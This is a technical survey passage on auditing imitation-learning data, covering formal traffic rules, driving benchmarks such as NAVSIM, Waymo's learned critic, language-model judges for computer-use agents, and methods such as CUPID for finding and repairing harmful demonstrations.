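G( crosses line ⇒ O[0,3]( within 2 m of line ∧ speed ≤ 0.1 m/s ) )

Here are two invented recordings, with one measurement per second. A negative distance means that the car has crossed the line.

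| Second | Driver A: distance (m) | Driver A: speed (m/s) | Driver B: distance (m) | Driver B: speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.0 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| 4 | −0.9 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 5 | −3.5 | 3.0 | −2.0 | 3.0 |

Driver A is over the line at second 4. The lowest speed in the three seconds before that was 1.8 m/s (4 miles per hour), so the recording fails. Driver B is over the line at second 5 and stood still at seconds 2 and 3, so the recording passes.

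Every number in the formula can cause mistakes. If the sensor reads 0.2 m/s when the car is standing still, all full stops fail. Without the two-meter condition, a driver could stop behind another car, follow it across the line, and still pass. A careful driver who stops, then creeps forward for four seconds to see past a hedge, fails because the stop is no longer within the last three seconds.

The law on following distance needs some physics. German drivers must stay far enough back to stop safely even if the car ahead brakes suddenly. If both cars can brake at the same rate *b*, and the driver behind reacts after δ seconds, the required distance is roughly

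d = v_behind · δ + (v_behind² − v_ahead²) / 2b

With both cars at 30 m/s (67 mph) and a reaction time of one second, that is 30 meters. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, write the test for highways as follows:

G( same lane ∧ other car ahead ∧ ¬O[0,t_c]( cut-in ∧ P(¬cut-in) ) ⇒ safe distance )

P refers to the previous moment, so the inner bracket is true just when a cut-in begins. If another car cuts in, the driver behind has t_c seconds to restore the distance before the test counts a violation. Without this exception, the test would flag a driver who did nothing wrong. A companion paper, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff's *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, extends the approach to intersections, including those with traffic signs.

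Traffic law often omits the number that a test needs. For example, drivers may pass on the right in dense traffic, but the code does not define "dense", so Esterle and colleagues chose eight or more vehicles within 20 meters. Overtaking requires a "substantially higher" speed, which a court had interpreted as 10 km/h faster for trucks, and they applied the same figure to cars. They also found that the rules on right of way contradict those on taking turns to merge. A formal rule therefore partly reflects the engineers' judgment, but anyone can read it and object.

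### What rules find in recorded driving

Esterle and colleagues ran their tests on recordings of merging traffic in Germany and China. Drivers were too close to the car ahead about 8% of the time in the German recordings and 4% in the Chinese ones. In both, about one lane change in four left too little room for the car behind. Dividing these lane-change violations by the total recording time would make them seem very rare, because the test treats a lane change as a single instant. An auditor should calculate the violation rate only over the moments when the rule applied.

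Esterle and colleagues left counting the false alarms among these violations to later work. One comparison suggests there could be many for some rules. Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations*, applied the same limits to four datasets. The table shows the share of road users that exceeded each limit, using the training portion where a dataset has one.

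| Dataset | Recorded from | Speed above 14 m/s | Acceleration or braking above 6 m/s² | Less than 2 seconds from a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyft | Cars | 4.48% | 9.57% | 0.05% |
| Argoverse 2 | Cars | 6.32% | 11.66% | 0.42% |
| nuPlan | Cars | 1.32% | 1.32% | 0.00% |
| DeepUrban | Drones | 3.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

In the Argoverse 2 recordings, one road user in nine appeared to accelerate or brake at 6 m/s², a change of 13 miles per hour every second, but practically none did in DeepUrban. That difference is hard to believe, and Kurenkov and colleagues attribute it to noise in the data. The Lyft set contains speeds of almost 100 m/s, over 200 miles per hour. Some Lyft cars also appeared to be more than three meters over a solid line, probably because the software had estimated their size or direction incorrectly.

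Most of the acceleration flags are likely errors in the recordings, like the overlapping vehicles with the lowest following-distance scores in *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior*. The speed limit is a typical urban one, so a car driving legally on a faster road also fails. Kurenkov and colleagues interpret the higher share of near-collisions in Argoverse 2 as a real difference in driving, but noise may explain part of it because their time-to-collision estimate uses each car's measured acceleration.

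### The human score in NAVSIM

Researchers also use rules to grade driving models, and the grades for the human drivers in the same recordings are useful to an auditor. *NAVSIM* (2024), a popular benchmark, simulates a planned route for four seconds and computes

score = NC · DAC · (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that are its fault, and DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable area. TTC is 1 if the car always stays at least a minimum time away from a collision and 0 otherwise. C measures comfort. EP compares the car's progress with a safe maximum estimated by a rule-based planner.

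Human drivers scored 91% on the full dataset. A program that held its speed and direction scored 79%, because most driving is uneventful. The benchmark's designers then removed the scenes that this program handled well, along with every scene where the human scored below 80%, partly to get rid of annotation errors. On the remaining scenes, the humans scored 95% and the program scored 22%.

*TerraTransfer++* (2026) reports that humans scored 100 for collisions, drivable area and time to collision, 99.9 for comfort and 87.5 for progress on the filtered test. The filter guarantees most of this near-perfect result. A driver who fails on time to collision can score at most 7/12, or 58%, so the filter removes the scene. The five points that humans lost overall come almost entirely from progress, because people drove more slowly than the planner estimated they could. The filter discarded any dangerous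 human driving in the dataset along with the faulty annotations, so an auditor would have to start with the discarded scenes.

The second version of NAVSIM has more rules, and human drivers score 90.3 on it, according to *SimWAM* (2026). *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) explains that it also waives the penalty for breaking a rule if the human driver broke the same rule in that scene. *MORE* (2026) calls this waiver the "human-reference filter". It is fair when the human crossed a line to get around a parked truck. But at a stop sign, the same waiver would excuse a model in 199 cases out of 200, and the rule could no longer detect a habit that the model shares with human drivers.

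### Exceptions

Ranking the rules is a better way to handle justified violations. *ScenicRules* (2026) uses a "rulebook" that gives each rule a weight of 2^m, where *m* is the number of rules with lower priority. If four rules each have their own rank, with the collision rule at the top, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1. Breaking all three lower rules adds a penalty of 7, which is less than the 8 for a collision. A driver who crosses a solid line to avoid a child therefore gets a better score than one who stays in the lane and hits the child.

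An auditor who sees only the score can't tell this driver from one who crosses the line for no reason, because both broke the same rule. The auditor would also have to estimate what the driver could have done instead, for example by simulating other routes from the same moment and checking whether any broke only less important rules.

Rules are probably most valuable where the correct behavior is clear but demonstrations of it are scarce. *TrafficSignBench* notes that models trained on demonstrations learn traffic rules only implicitly and see few unusual cases. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026), a model trained on demonstrations followed the UK Highway Code's rule on safe speed in at least 98% of cases in clear weather, on wet roads and in poor visibility. On icy roads it did so in only 43.6% of cases, which the researchers attribute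 to the demonstrators often breaking the rule themselves. Further training with rewards for following the rules raised compliance on icy roads to 100%. It raised compliance with another rule by only about two to four percentage points, so a formal rule does not guarantee that a model will learn to follow it.

### Asking people to rate the options

Some situations are too unusual for the rules. A time-to-collision test requires the position and path of every object, which are hard to obtain for a flock of birds, and a test for staying on the road penalizes a driver who leaves it to avoid a crash. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives these examples to explain why Waymo had people rate driving in rare situations.

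The dataset has 4,021 clips of 20 seconds each, from both manual and autonomous driving. For each clip, trained raters find the moment when the driver must make an important decision. A model proposes up to 64 ways to continue, software narrows them to about a dozen, and the raters choose three, at least one of which must be good. Each chosen continuation starts with 10 points. Raters deduct two points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one point for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. They can deduct more when several problems occur together.

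Under these rules, a route with one safety violation and no other fault gets 8 points, the same as one with both needless braking and slow progress. An auditor would need to see the separate deductions, because the total does not show whether a driver was dangerous or just timid. The raters can also see how other road users later moved, which helps them spot a collision but risks hindsight bias.

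To score a new route, Waymo compares it with the three rated ones. A route close enough to a rated one gets the same score, and a route further away gets less, down to a minimum of 4. *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the driving recorded in the clips scores 8.13 on average. Its model, trained to imitate recorded driving, scored 8.12, so by this measure it had nothing more to gain from copying these drivers. The researchers then trained it further on human ratings of fewer than 500 scenes, and its score on a separate test rose from 7.91 to 7.99. This small improvement came from human judgments of the driving rather than from more driving to copy.

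Xu and colleagues also found that a model's distance from the driver's recorded route was only loosely related to its rating. This is a problem for audits that treat a large distance as an error by the model or the driver.

### Waymo's critic

People rated about 500 of these clips for training and validation, while Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week. The company therefore uses a learned critic. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a post from December 2025, describes the following cycle:

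1. The critic searches the logs of driverless trips and flags driving that could have been better.
2. Waymo generates improved versions of that behavior and uses them to train the driving model.
3. The simulator tests the improvements, and the critic checks that they fixed the problem.
4. The new version goes on the road only if Waymo's safety framework finds no unreasonable risk.

The cycle repairs bad examples instead of deleting them, so the model also learns what to do in the situations where it failed. But repairing an example can do more damage than deleting it when the critic is wrong. If the critic flags a correct maneuver, Waymo could replace it with a worse one, and the same critic would then check the result.

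Waymo warns in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) that without a strong critic the driver risks "grading its own homework". But according to the December post, the driver, the simulator and the critic all come from the same model, the Waymo Foundation Model. Waymo adapts it into a large "teacher" for each role, then trains smaller models to imitate the teachers.

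Suppose the foundation model has learned to treat a person crouching beside a parked car as part of the car. The driving model passes too close, and the critic does not flag the moment because it finds no pedestrian in the log. If an engineer tests the scene anyway, the simulator may show the person as an object that never moves. Shadow mode has the same problem of correlated errors, but here three models share the error instead of two.

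The critic can still be useful even though it shares a foundation with the driving model, because it learns a different task and can examine a whole log after the trip, while the driving model has to act immediately. The foundation model also outputs explicit lists of objects and road features, which software can check against physical facts. How much this helps is unclear, because neither post reports what share of bad driving the critic finds or what share of its flags are correct.

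Waymo names several safeguards outside the critic. Experts review the evidence before the company deploys a new version, and riders and local communities report problems. A separate validation layer in the car checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks those that fail. Waymo calls this layer independent, but according to the December post, the foundation model produces "signals for trajectory validation", so the layer may share some of the model's perception errors. The layer also protects people on the road, but it protects the training data only if Waymo uses the layer's interventions to find bad examples.

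Riders' reports really are independent of the model, but they tell Waymo mostly about what a passenger can feel or see.

In June 2026, Waymo introduced the Reference Driver, or ReD, a benchmark it developed with the Delft University of Technology. ReD simulates how a careful and competent person would avoid a crash. It updates its estimate of what other road users will do, tracks how uncertain that estimate is, and chooses between braking, swerving or both. It can also slow down early to prevent a dangerous situation. The researchers based it on a neuroscience theory that people act to minimize surprise, and used no hand-written driving rules or human annotations.

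An auditor could run ReD from the start of a recorded near miss and check whether it avoids the conflict. If it brakes a second before the human did, the human was probably late, even if most drivers in the fleet would have been just as late. This works only for conflicts. ReD gives little reason to object to a rolling stop at an empty intersection, where there is nothing to collide with. ReD is also supposed to test Waymo's own cars, but the company has released the code for non-commercial research, so outsiders can examine it.

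### Judges for software agents

For agents that use websites and office programs, the critic is usually a language model that receives the task, the actions and some screenshots, and decides whether the agent succeeded. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 such judges on 1,302 runs that experts had reviewed, and also tested the fixed rules that the original benchmarks used.

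Precision and recall both matter for training data. Precision is the share of runs judged successful that really were, so when it is low, failures enter the dataset as successes. Recall is the share of real successes that the judge recognized, so when it is low, good demonstrations are left out. The table also includes two results for a newer judge, the Universal Verifier, from *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). Its precision was calculated from the error rates reported in the paper.

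| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks' fixed rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| Universal Verifier, Microsoft's own annotators | about 99% | 68% |
| Universal Verifier, outside annotators | about 60–65% | 69% |

Every language model judge in AgentRewardBench had a precision below 70%, meaning that more than 30% of the runs it marked as successful were failures. The judges often took the agent's written reasoning as evidence. In one run, the task was to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge reported a purchase.

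The fixed rules had the opposite weakness and could reject correct answers. When asked for the national park nearest to Maine's largest city, an agent correctly named Acadia in a full sentence, but the rule rejected the answer because it accepted only the exact words "Acadia National Park".

Side effects were far harder to judge. Depending on its input, one model flagged 32% to 76% of the runs in which experts had seen unnecessary and potentially harmful actions. Its precision was only about 7%, so roughly 13 out of 14 warnings were false.

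Newer models have since overtaken the ones these judges used, but upgrading the model does not automatically solve the problem. When Rosset and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in an older judge, the judge passed 10% of failures on their own test set, down from 45%, but rejected 44% of successes, up from 24%.

Changing the procedure gave better results. The Universal Verifier writes its criteria from the task alone, before it processes the run, so it cannot fit them to what the agent did. It then picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and checks separately for side effects, such as a warranty that nobody asked for. It also scores the process separately from the outcome. An agent that does everything right but reaches a login page and has no password fails the task, yet can still get full marks for its process. Such a run may be worth imitating up to the login page,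 but a filter based only on success would discard it.

The large gap between the verifier's two precision figures shows how much depends on the data. It passed 1% of the failed runs in the first set and 8% in the second. Both rates are low, but only about one run in six had succeeded in the second set, compared with more than half in the first. With so many failures, a rate of 8% was enough for more than a third of the runs that passed to be failures. (The second set has only 106 runs, so the figure is rough.)

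Where software can inspect the result directly, a fixed check can do better than a language model. In *OpenComputer* (2026), hand-written checks agreed with human verdicts on 113 of 120 runs, and a language-model judge agreed on 95. The checks could read the state of the application, such as whether a file had the right contents, while the judge worked from the recorded steps and screenshots. The rules in AgentRewardBench did worse partly because they compared wording.

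Recordings of office workers would be harder to judge than any of these runs. Although the workers don't write misleading explanations of their clicks, they also don't record what the task was, so a judge would have to guess the goal from the behavior. If a worker neatly pays the wrong invoice, the best guess is that the worker meant to pay it.

### Who checks the critic?

A critic's verdicts are useful only if somebody knows how often they are wrong. Measuring this requires cases with known answers. Those answers come from people, another model or a rule, any of which can also be wrong, so each check seems to need another check.

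Tests of language-model judges show that this is a practical problem. In AgentRewardBench, two experts agreed 89.3% of the time on whether a run had succeeded. When Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 runs that the benchmark's experts had labeled successful, they counted 8 as failures under their own guidelines. They also showed outside annotators the Universal Verifier's reasoning, and the annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues attribute these changes to failures that the annotators had missed at first, which is plausible because a missing step in a long run is easy to overlook and easy to confirm. But some annotators could also have abandoned a correct verdict because they found the reasoning persuasive, and the resulting agreement would look the same.

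One reply is that judging is easier than doing. Many people who could never land an airplane can tell that a landing was hard, and checking that the cereal is still in the cart takes less skill than finding it. This argument works for mistakes with a visible result, but it is weak for a rolling stop, because the judge needs to know the law and the risk and can't learn either from watching the clip.

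Later events in a recording are a second source of labels. If a worker presses "Delete" and ten seconds later opens the trash folder to restore the message, the recording shows that the click was a mistake. A critic that reads to the end can label that click without human help, but it can't use this method to catch mistakes the worker never notices.

Physical outcomes, such as whether a car crashed or a payment arrived, provide the most reliable answers because they don't depend on reviewers' opinions. After over 100 million driverless miles, Waymo reports more than ten times fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers have. This is strong evidence that its whole system, including the critic, leads to safe driving. However, it doesn't show which of the critic's individual verdicts were wrong, and it provides little information about faults that seldom cause injuries.

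These replies reduce the need for trusted labels but don't remove it. To measure a critic's error rate, a company needs correct answers only for a random sample of clips that includes some the critic passed. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) used roughly this method. Two language models from different companies labeled 150 agent runs and disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure in 74. People reviewed all 74, plus 30 of the 76 on which the models agreed, since both models could have made the same mistake. For a habit like the rolling stop, reviewers would also need the text of the law.

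## Which bad demonstrations harm the trained agent?

A perfectly reliable critic would identify only which of a company's recordings are bad. To decide which to remove, the company also has to know how training on a mixture of good and bad recordings affects the agent. Some bad recordings do little harm, and removing clumsy ones can make the agent worse.

### What a policy learns from a mixture

Suppose that in situation *s*, a share e(s) of the recorded actions are bad. A behavior-cloning policy that fits the data perfectly reproduces the mixture:

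π(a | s) = (1 − e(s)) · π_good(a | s) + e(s) · π_bad(a | s)

If 5% of drivers cut off cyclists at a certain kind of junction, the policy will cut them off there about 5% of the time. Bad actions can be far more common in one situation than in the whole dataset. For example, if they make up 0.1% of a dataset but all occur in a situation that makes up 0.2% of it, the policy will choose wrongly half the time in that situation.

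Some policies instead predict a single action, and training minimizes the squared difference between that prediction and the recorded action. They learn the average:

a(s) = (1 − e(s)) · ā_good(s) + e(s) · ā_bad(s)

Here ā is the average of the good or the bad actions. These invented examples show what averaging does:

| Recorded behavior | Average of 100 recordings | Average of 10,000 recordings |
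|---|---|---|
| Drivers aim for the middle of the lane and typically miss by 20 cm, in random directions | About 2 cm off | About 0.2 cm off |
| 30% of drivers follow one second behind the next car, the rest two seconds | About 1.7 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| Half of the drivers pass a fallen branch 1.5 m to the left, half 1.5 m to the right | Into the branch | Into the branch |

Only the effect of the random misses shrinks as the dataset grows. The policy drives into the branch even though nobody made a mistake there, so a search for bad recordings would find nothing to remove. A diffusion policy, which can represent several actions for the same situation, would pass the branch on one side or the other, but it would also copy the drivers who follow too closely about 30% of the time.

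Errors can do much more harm when they all go in the same direction. In *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, Chen, Yong and Sun (2025) corrupted about 20% of the situations and 20% of the actions in 10,000 recorded steps of a simulated robot arm picking up an object. When they shifted the corrupted values by 0.4 in either direction, so that the shifts canceled out on average, a behavior-cloning policy succeeded 45.4% of the time, compared with 8.8% when every shift went in the same direction.

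The balanced errors also harmed the policy, since it reached 89.2% after the researchers repaired the data. One likely reason is that the errors also affected the recorded situations, and averaging over actions doesn't correct those errors.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The mixture formula describes one decision, but an agent makes thousands in a row, and each one changes the situation it faces next. Ross and Bagnell gave the standard bound on the damage in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010):

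J(π) ≤ J(π*) + εT²

J is the expected total cost over T decisions, each of which costs at most 1. The expert is π*, and ε is the policy's average error rate in situations the expert would reach. T is squared because an error can occur at any of the T decisions, and its effects can last for up to T decisions.

A policy that makes ten decisions a second for 30 seconds, with an error rate of 0.1%, would make 0.3 errors on average if each error affected only one decision. If it never recovered from its first error, it would spend an average of about 41 of its 300 decisions off course. The bound allows up to 90. Most real policies do better than this worst case because they can recover from some errors.

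Agents learn to recover partly from demonstrators who made mistakes and corrected them. A driver who drifts toward the curb and steers back gives the agent an example that a perfect driver never would. A filter that removes every clumsy recording would also remove that example.

Researchers can test whether this loss matters using the RoboMimic benchmark (Mandlekar and colleagues, 2021). It includes 300 demonstrations per task, each labeled with the operator's skill level. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) used these labels to remove the least skilled demonstrations first. The average skill in the remaining data rose steadily, but the policies trained on it got consistently worse on two of three tasks.

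The smaller amount of data may explain part of this. How much data could be removed without hurting the policy also depended on the task. On one task, removing almost any demonstration lowered success, while on the easiest task, about 15% of the data was enough for the best result.

### Estimating the effect of one demonstration

A company could measure the harm directly by training a new policy without a given demonstration and comparing the results. For a million demonstrations, that would take a million training runs. Influence functions estimate the same difference from a single trained policy:

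Ψ(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ)

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, f for the performance measure, and ℓ(z; θ) for the training loss on demonstration *z*. The formula has three parts:

- ∇ℓ gives the direction in which the parameters would have to move to fit *z* worse. The minus sign reverses it.
- H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how strongly the whole dataset holds the parameters in place. Its inverse converts the pull from *z* into an actual movement.
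- ∇f gives the change in performance that results from this movement.

If Ψ(*z*) is negative, giving *z* more weight would make the policy worse. Removing *z* from a dataset of *n* demonstrations changes performance by roughly −Ψ(*z*)/*n*.

Suppose four drivers start braking 4, 4, 4 and 2 seconds before a stop line. A policy with a single parameter learns the average, 3.5 seconds. Suppose braking one second earlier would raise the policy's chance of stopping in time by 20 percentage points. With half the squared error as the loss, H is 1. The late driver's influence is −0.2 × (3.5 − 2) = −0.30, and each of the others has an influence of −0.2 × (3.5 − 4) = +0.10. The formula predicts that removing the late driver would raise the chance of stopping in time by 0.30/4 = 0.075, or 7.5 percentage points. Retraining without that driver would give 4 seconds and raise it by 10 points. The estimate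 is too low because the formula assumes a tiny change to the dataset, while removing one of four drivers is a large change.

The main obstacle is the size of H, which has a row and a column for every parameter. A policy with ten million parameters would need a table of 100 trillion numbers. Agia and colleagues therefore compress each gradient to 4,000 numbers with a random projection, which shrinks the table to 16 million numbers. They still have to compute gradients for all the training data, which takes about as much computation as training the policy.

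### From prediction error to success

An influence function can use any performance measure, and the choice determines which demonstrations count as harmful. The usual choice is the error in predicting held-out data. But a policy can predict recorded actions well and still fail when it is in control, as in open-loop tests of driving models. CUPID therefore uses the policy's own results:

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
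2. Run it, 100 times in simulation or 25 times on a real robot, and score each run +1 for success or −1 for failure.
3. Estimate how much each demonstrated step raised or lowered the probability of each action in these runs.
4. Multiply these effects by the score of the run, add them up for each demonstration, and average over the runs.

For a demonstration ξ and *m* runs τ of length T, the result is

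Ψ(ξ) = (1/m) Σ_τ (R(τ)/T) Σ_(s′,a′)∈τ Σ_(s,a)∈ξ Ψ_a((s′,a′), (s,a))

R(τ) is the score of the run, and Ψ_a is the effect of one demonstrated step on one action in the run. A demonstration gets a low score if it made the actions in failed runs more likely. This requires knowing only whether each run succeeded, so nobody has to judge the demonstration itself.

Agia and colleagues tested CUPID on three simulated tasks and three with a real robot arm. In one of the real tasks, the arm tied a rope in a figure-eight pattern, and the 160 demonstrations ranged from smooth to full of retries. CUPID raised the success rate by 38% on average.

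The other two real tasks had no clumsy demonstrations. In one, the robot had to get a box under a shelf. It slid the box in 80 demonstrations, and in 40 it first picked the box up and moved it into a better position. The researchers then changed the weight distribution inside the box, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the box and failed every time. After CUPID rebalanced the data, the policy succeeded in 84–88% of runs.

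In the last task, the robot pulled a book from a shelf. It had to pull differently if another book lay on top, but most demonstrations of that situation had a dark background. The policy had partly learned to rely on the background, and it succeeded in only 11 of 25 runs against a white background. When trained on the data CUPID selected, it succeeded in 21.

A reviewer who watched any one of these box or book demonstrations would have seen a robot doing its job properly. The sliding demonstrations became harmful only when the box changed, and the book demonstrations were harmful only in combination, so a rule or critic that judges one recording at a time would not have flagged them.

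CUPID (Agia et al.) also reports that choosing demonstrations by general measures of quality sometimes led to worse policies than choosing them at random. In the box task, for example, these measures favored sliding because it was smoother and more uniform. Similarly, the best fault detector in Bedi's tests did not produce the best policy.

A version of CUPID with an added quality score did best on simulated demonstrations of mixed skill, but it brought little or no benefit on the box and book tasks.

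### Trusted examples instead of test runs

Test runs are expensive on a robot and dangerous in a car. Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, compare the training data with a small set of good demonstrations instead. Their method drops H from the formula and scores each training step by how closely its gradient *g* matches that of a step in the good set:

score(s, a) = max over (s′, a′) in the good set of g(s′, a′)ᵀ g(s, a)

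The gradients all have length 1, so a score of 1 means learning from the training step would change the policy in exactly the same direction as learning from the good step. Each demonstration's score is the average of its steps' scores.

Other methods average similarity over the good set, but Lee and colleagues take the maximum because each good demonstration contains many different movements. Suppose a useful grasping step has a similarity of 0.9 with one grasping step in the good set and 0 with nine steps of reaching and lifting, while a useless step has a similarity of 0.1 with all ten. The averages are 0.09 and 0.10, which would rank the useless step higher. The maxima are 0.9 and 0.1, which rank the useful step higher. In their banana-grasping experiment, replacing the maximum with the average lowered both selection accuracy and the policy's success. One weakness of the maximum is that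 a step that supports one good example and works against another still gets full credit for the first.

In simulation, the researchers mixed 100 successful and 100 failed attempts to put a can in the right bin, and used ten more successes as the good set. Of the steps the method selected, 99.4% came from successful attempts, compared with 67.8% for the best competing method. The policy trained on them succeeded 99.2% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the best competitor. With the real banana, where 40 of the 100 demonstrations were failures, the policy succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with 56.7% for the best competitor.

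The researchers used the true number of successes to decide how many demonstrations to keep, much as Pickler and colleagues used a true count in their tests of label checks. Keeping fewer also helped on the banana task, but the number kept still affected the result. As with a critic, any faults in the good set become part of the standard used to judge demonstrations.

When no set of good demonstrations was available, Lee and colleagues used the policy's own attempts to open a cabinet, 5 successful and 15 failed. They scored each demonstration by its similarity to the successes minus its similarity to the failures. The policy trained on the data selected this way did better than the original policy.

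### Cheaper signals

*Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) also starts from test runs but does not use influence functions. Its method, Demo-SCORE, trains a small classifier to tell whether a moment comes from a successful or a failed run, then discards the demonstrations whose moments look more like those of failed runs. All the original demonstrations had succeeded, but some used techniques that a robot could not copy reliably, such as picking up a spoon by its edge.

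Demo-SCORE can attribute failures to something that only accompanies their cause. When Agia and colleagues applied their own version of it to the book task, it appeared to single out the book on top instead of the misleading background. They couldn't use it for the box task because it needs both successful and failed runs.

*SCIZOR* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, needs neither test runs nor trusted examples. It trains a model to estimate how much time has passed between two moments in a demonstration. If a two-second segment looks like only half a second of normal progress, its score is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and segments with high scores are candidates for removal. The final score also takes the rest of the demonstration into account, since a careless operator probably makes mistakes throughout. *SCIZOR* also removes segments that closely repeat others in both images and actions.

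Filtering by progress score can remove a failed grasp from a demonstration and keep the successful second attempt. This would be risky for driving, because a car waiting for a pedestrian is behaving correctly but makes no progress. Removing repetition might help with a common bad habit such as rolling stops, because it would remove many of the nearly identical rolling stops and keep the rare full stop. But two segments count as repetitions only if their similarity is above 0.99, and real intersections may differ too much to meet that threshold.

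*Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (2025) measures how well the situations in a dataset predict the actions:

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

H is entropy. The value is high when the robot's actions vary overall but are predictable in each situation. The method estimates this value from nearest neighbors and scores each demonstration by its contribution. Erratic operators lower the value, but a consistent bad habit does not, because an operator who rolls through every stop sign is as predictable as one who always stops.

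*DataMIL* (2025) uses a datamodel, which predicts a policy's performance based on which data it was trained on. It measures performance by the policy's error on a set of target demonstrations. The method takes several times as much compute as training a policy on all the data.

The reported gains are not directly comparable, because the tasks and starting points differ:

| Method | Signal | Scale | Result |
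|---|---|---|---|
| CUPID, Agia and colleagues | Effect on success in test runs | 120–300 demonstrations per task | 44% to 84% on the book task |
| Quality over Quantity, Lee and colleagues | Effect on learning a few good demonstrations | 80–200 demonstrations | 86.7% on the banana task, against 56.7% for the best competitor |
| Demo-SCORE, Chen, Lessing and colleagues | Resemblance to successful or failed runs | Can work with fewer than 100 test runs | 15–35 points more success |
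| SCIZOR, Zhang and colleagues | Progress and repetition | Includes a collection of over a million recordings | 15.4% average improvement |
| *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* | Varied but predictable actions | 300 demonstrations per task in CUPID's tests | Selected the most skilled demonstrations, but CUPID's policies did as well or better |
| *DataMIL* | Predicted effect on error in a target task | 1,200 demonstrations in a later comparison | 62.5% success, against 25.8% with all the data |

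That later comparison comes from Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TUCO*. They had ten successful real-robot runs for each of three tasks, and used each method to choose 600 of 1,200 simulated demonstrations to add to the training data. Random selection averaged 25.8% success, no better than using all 1,200. DataMIL reached 62.5%, CUPID 73.3% and their own method 85.8%, with 40 attempts per task.

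If demonstrations are ranked one at a time, the ten most helpful may all teach the same thing. Zhu and colleagues therefore build on CUPID's score with a method that also favors demonstrations that affect different runs. This improved CUPID's results by an average of 2.1 points over a larger set of simulated tests. The simulated demonstrations in these experiments were bad mainly in that they didn't transfer well to a real robot, so we can learn little from the results about human mistakes.

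No published study has tested these methods on anything like a fleet's driving data. One practical option is to audit with a small model. The data that CUPID selected for small policies also improved π0, a large general-purpose robot model, on both tasks Agia and colleagues tried. Before that, π0 could not do either task reliably, so its broad training had not made it robust to bad demonstrations.

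### What to do with a flagged demonstration

Dropping a demonstration is the simplest remedy, but it removes whatever was useful in it, which is why relabeling worked better in Holk and colleagues' tests. However, relabeling a driving mistake requires someone or something to decide what the driver should have done.

Reweighting keeps the demonstration but reduces its effect. If a share *e* of the actions in a situation are bad and each gets a weight of *w*, their share of the mixture becomes

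we / (1 − e + we)

If 20% of actions are bad and each gets a quarter of the normal weight, their share of the total weight falls to 5.9%. Good actions that the method flagged by mistake also lose weight, but they still contribute to training.

Weighting the data still requires a way to choose the weights. Chen, Yong and Sun tested an older method that gives more weight to actions that earlier versions of the policy considered likely. It succeeded at picking up an object 52.9% of the time, compared with 51.4% for an ordinary ensemble of the same size. By design, the method also gives more weight to whatever most people do.

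Their own method repairs the data. It ranks situations and actions separately by local outlier factor, the same kind of density score tried on aircraft landings, and treats the less unusual half of each as reliable. Diffusion models learn from the reliable pairs which actions belong with which situations. If only the action looks wrong, the method reconstructs it from the situation. If only the situation looks wrong, it reconstructs the situation from the action. It discards pairs in which both look wrong.

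Repair raised success from 44.4% to 90.5% at picking up an object and from 68.0% to 79.6% at pushing one when the noise was ordinary random noise. When all the errors went in the same direction, repair raised success at picking up the object from 8.8% to 76.4%. Repair didn't help when the noise was spread evenly over a range, because the corrupted values didn't stand out from their neighbors. In that case, success was 74.8% before repair and 72.0% after.

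The choice of how much to trust was also delicate. Trusting 40% of the data instead of 50% reduced success from 90.5% to 32.6%.

These repairs worked on an expert program's demonstrations after the researchers had added random numbers to them. Chen, Yong and Sun acknowledge that the method doesn't correct accurate records of poor behavior. If 199 of 200 drivers roll through a stop sign, the trusted half would consist of rolling stops, and the method might change the one full stop into a rolling stop.

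A bad demonstration can also serve as an example of what to avoid. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, start with a small set of unsafe demonstrations, such as drivers running red lights, and a large set that is safe to varying degrees. A cost model learns to assign a higher total cost C to an unsafe demonstration N than to one from the large set, U:

P(N is less safe than U) = exp C(N) / (exp C(N) + exp C(U))

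The policy then minimizes the usual imitation loss plus a penalty for the future cost it expects:

loss = −log π(a | s) + α · Q(s, π(s))

Q is the expected cost from that point on, and α sets the weight of the penalty. The weight goes up when the policy's choices look more dangerous than the recorded ones.

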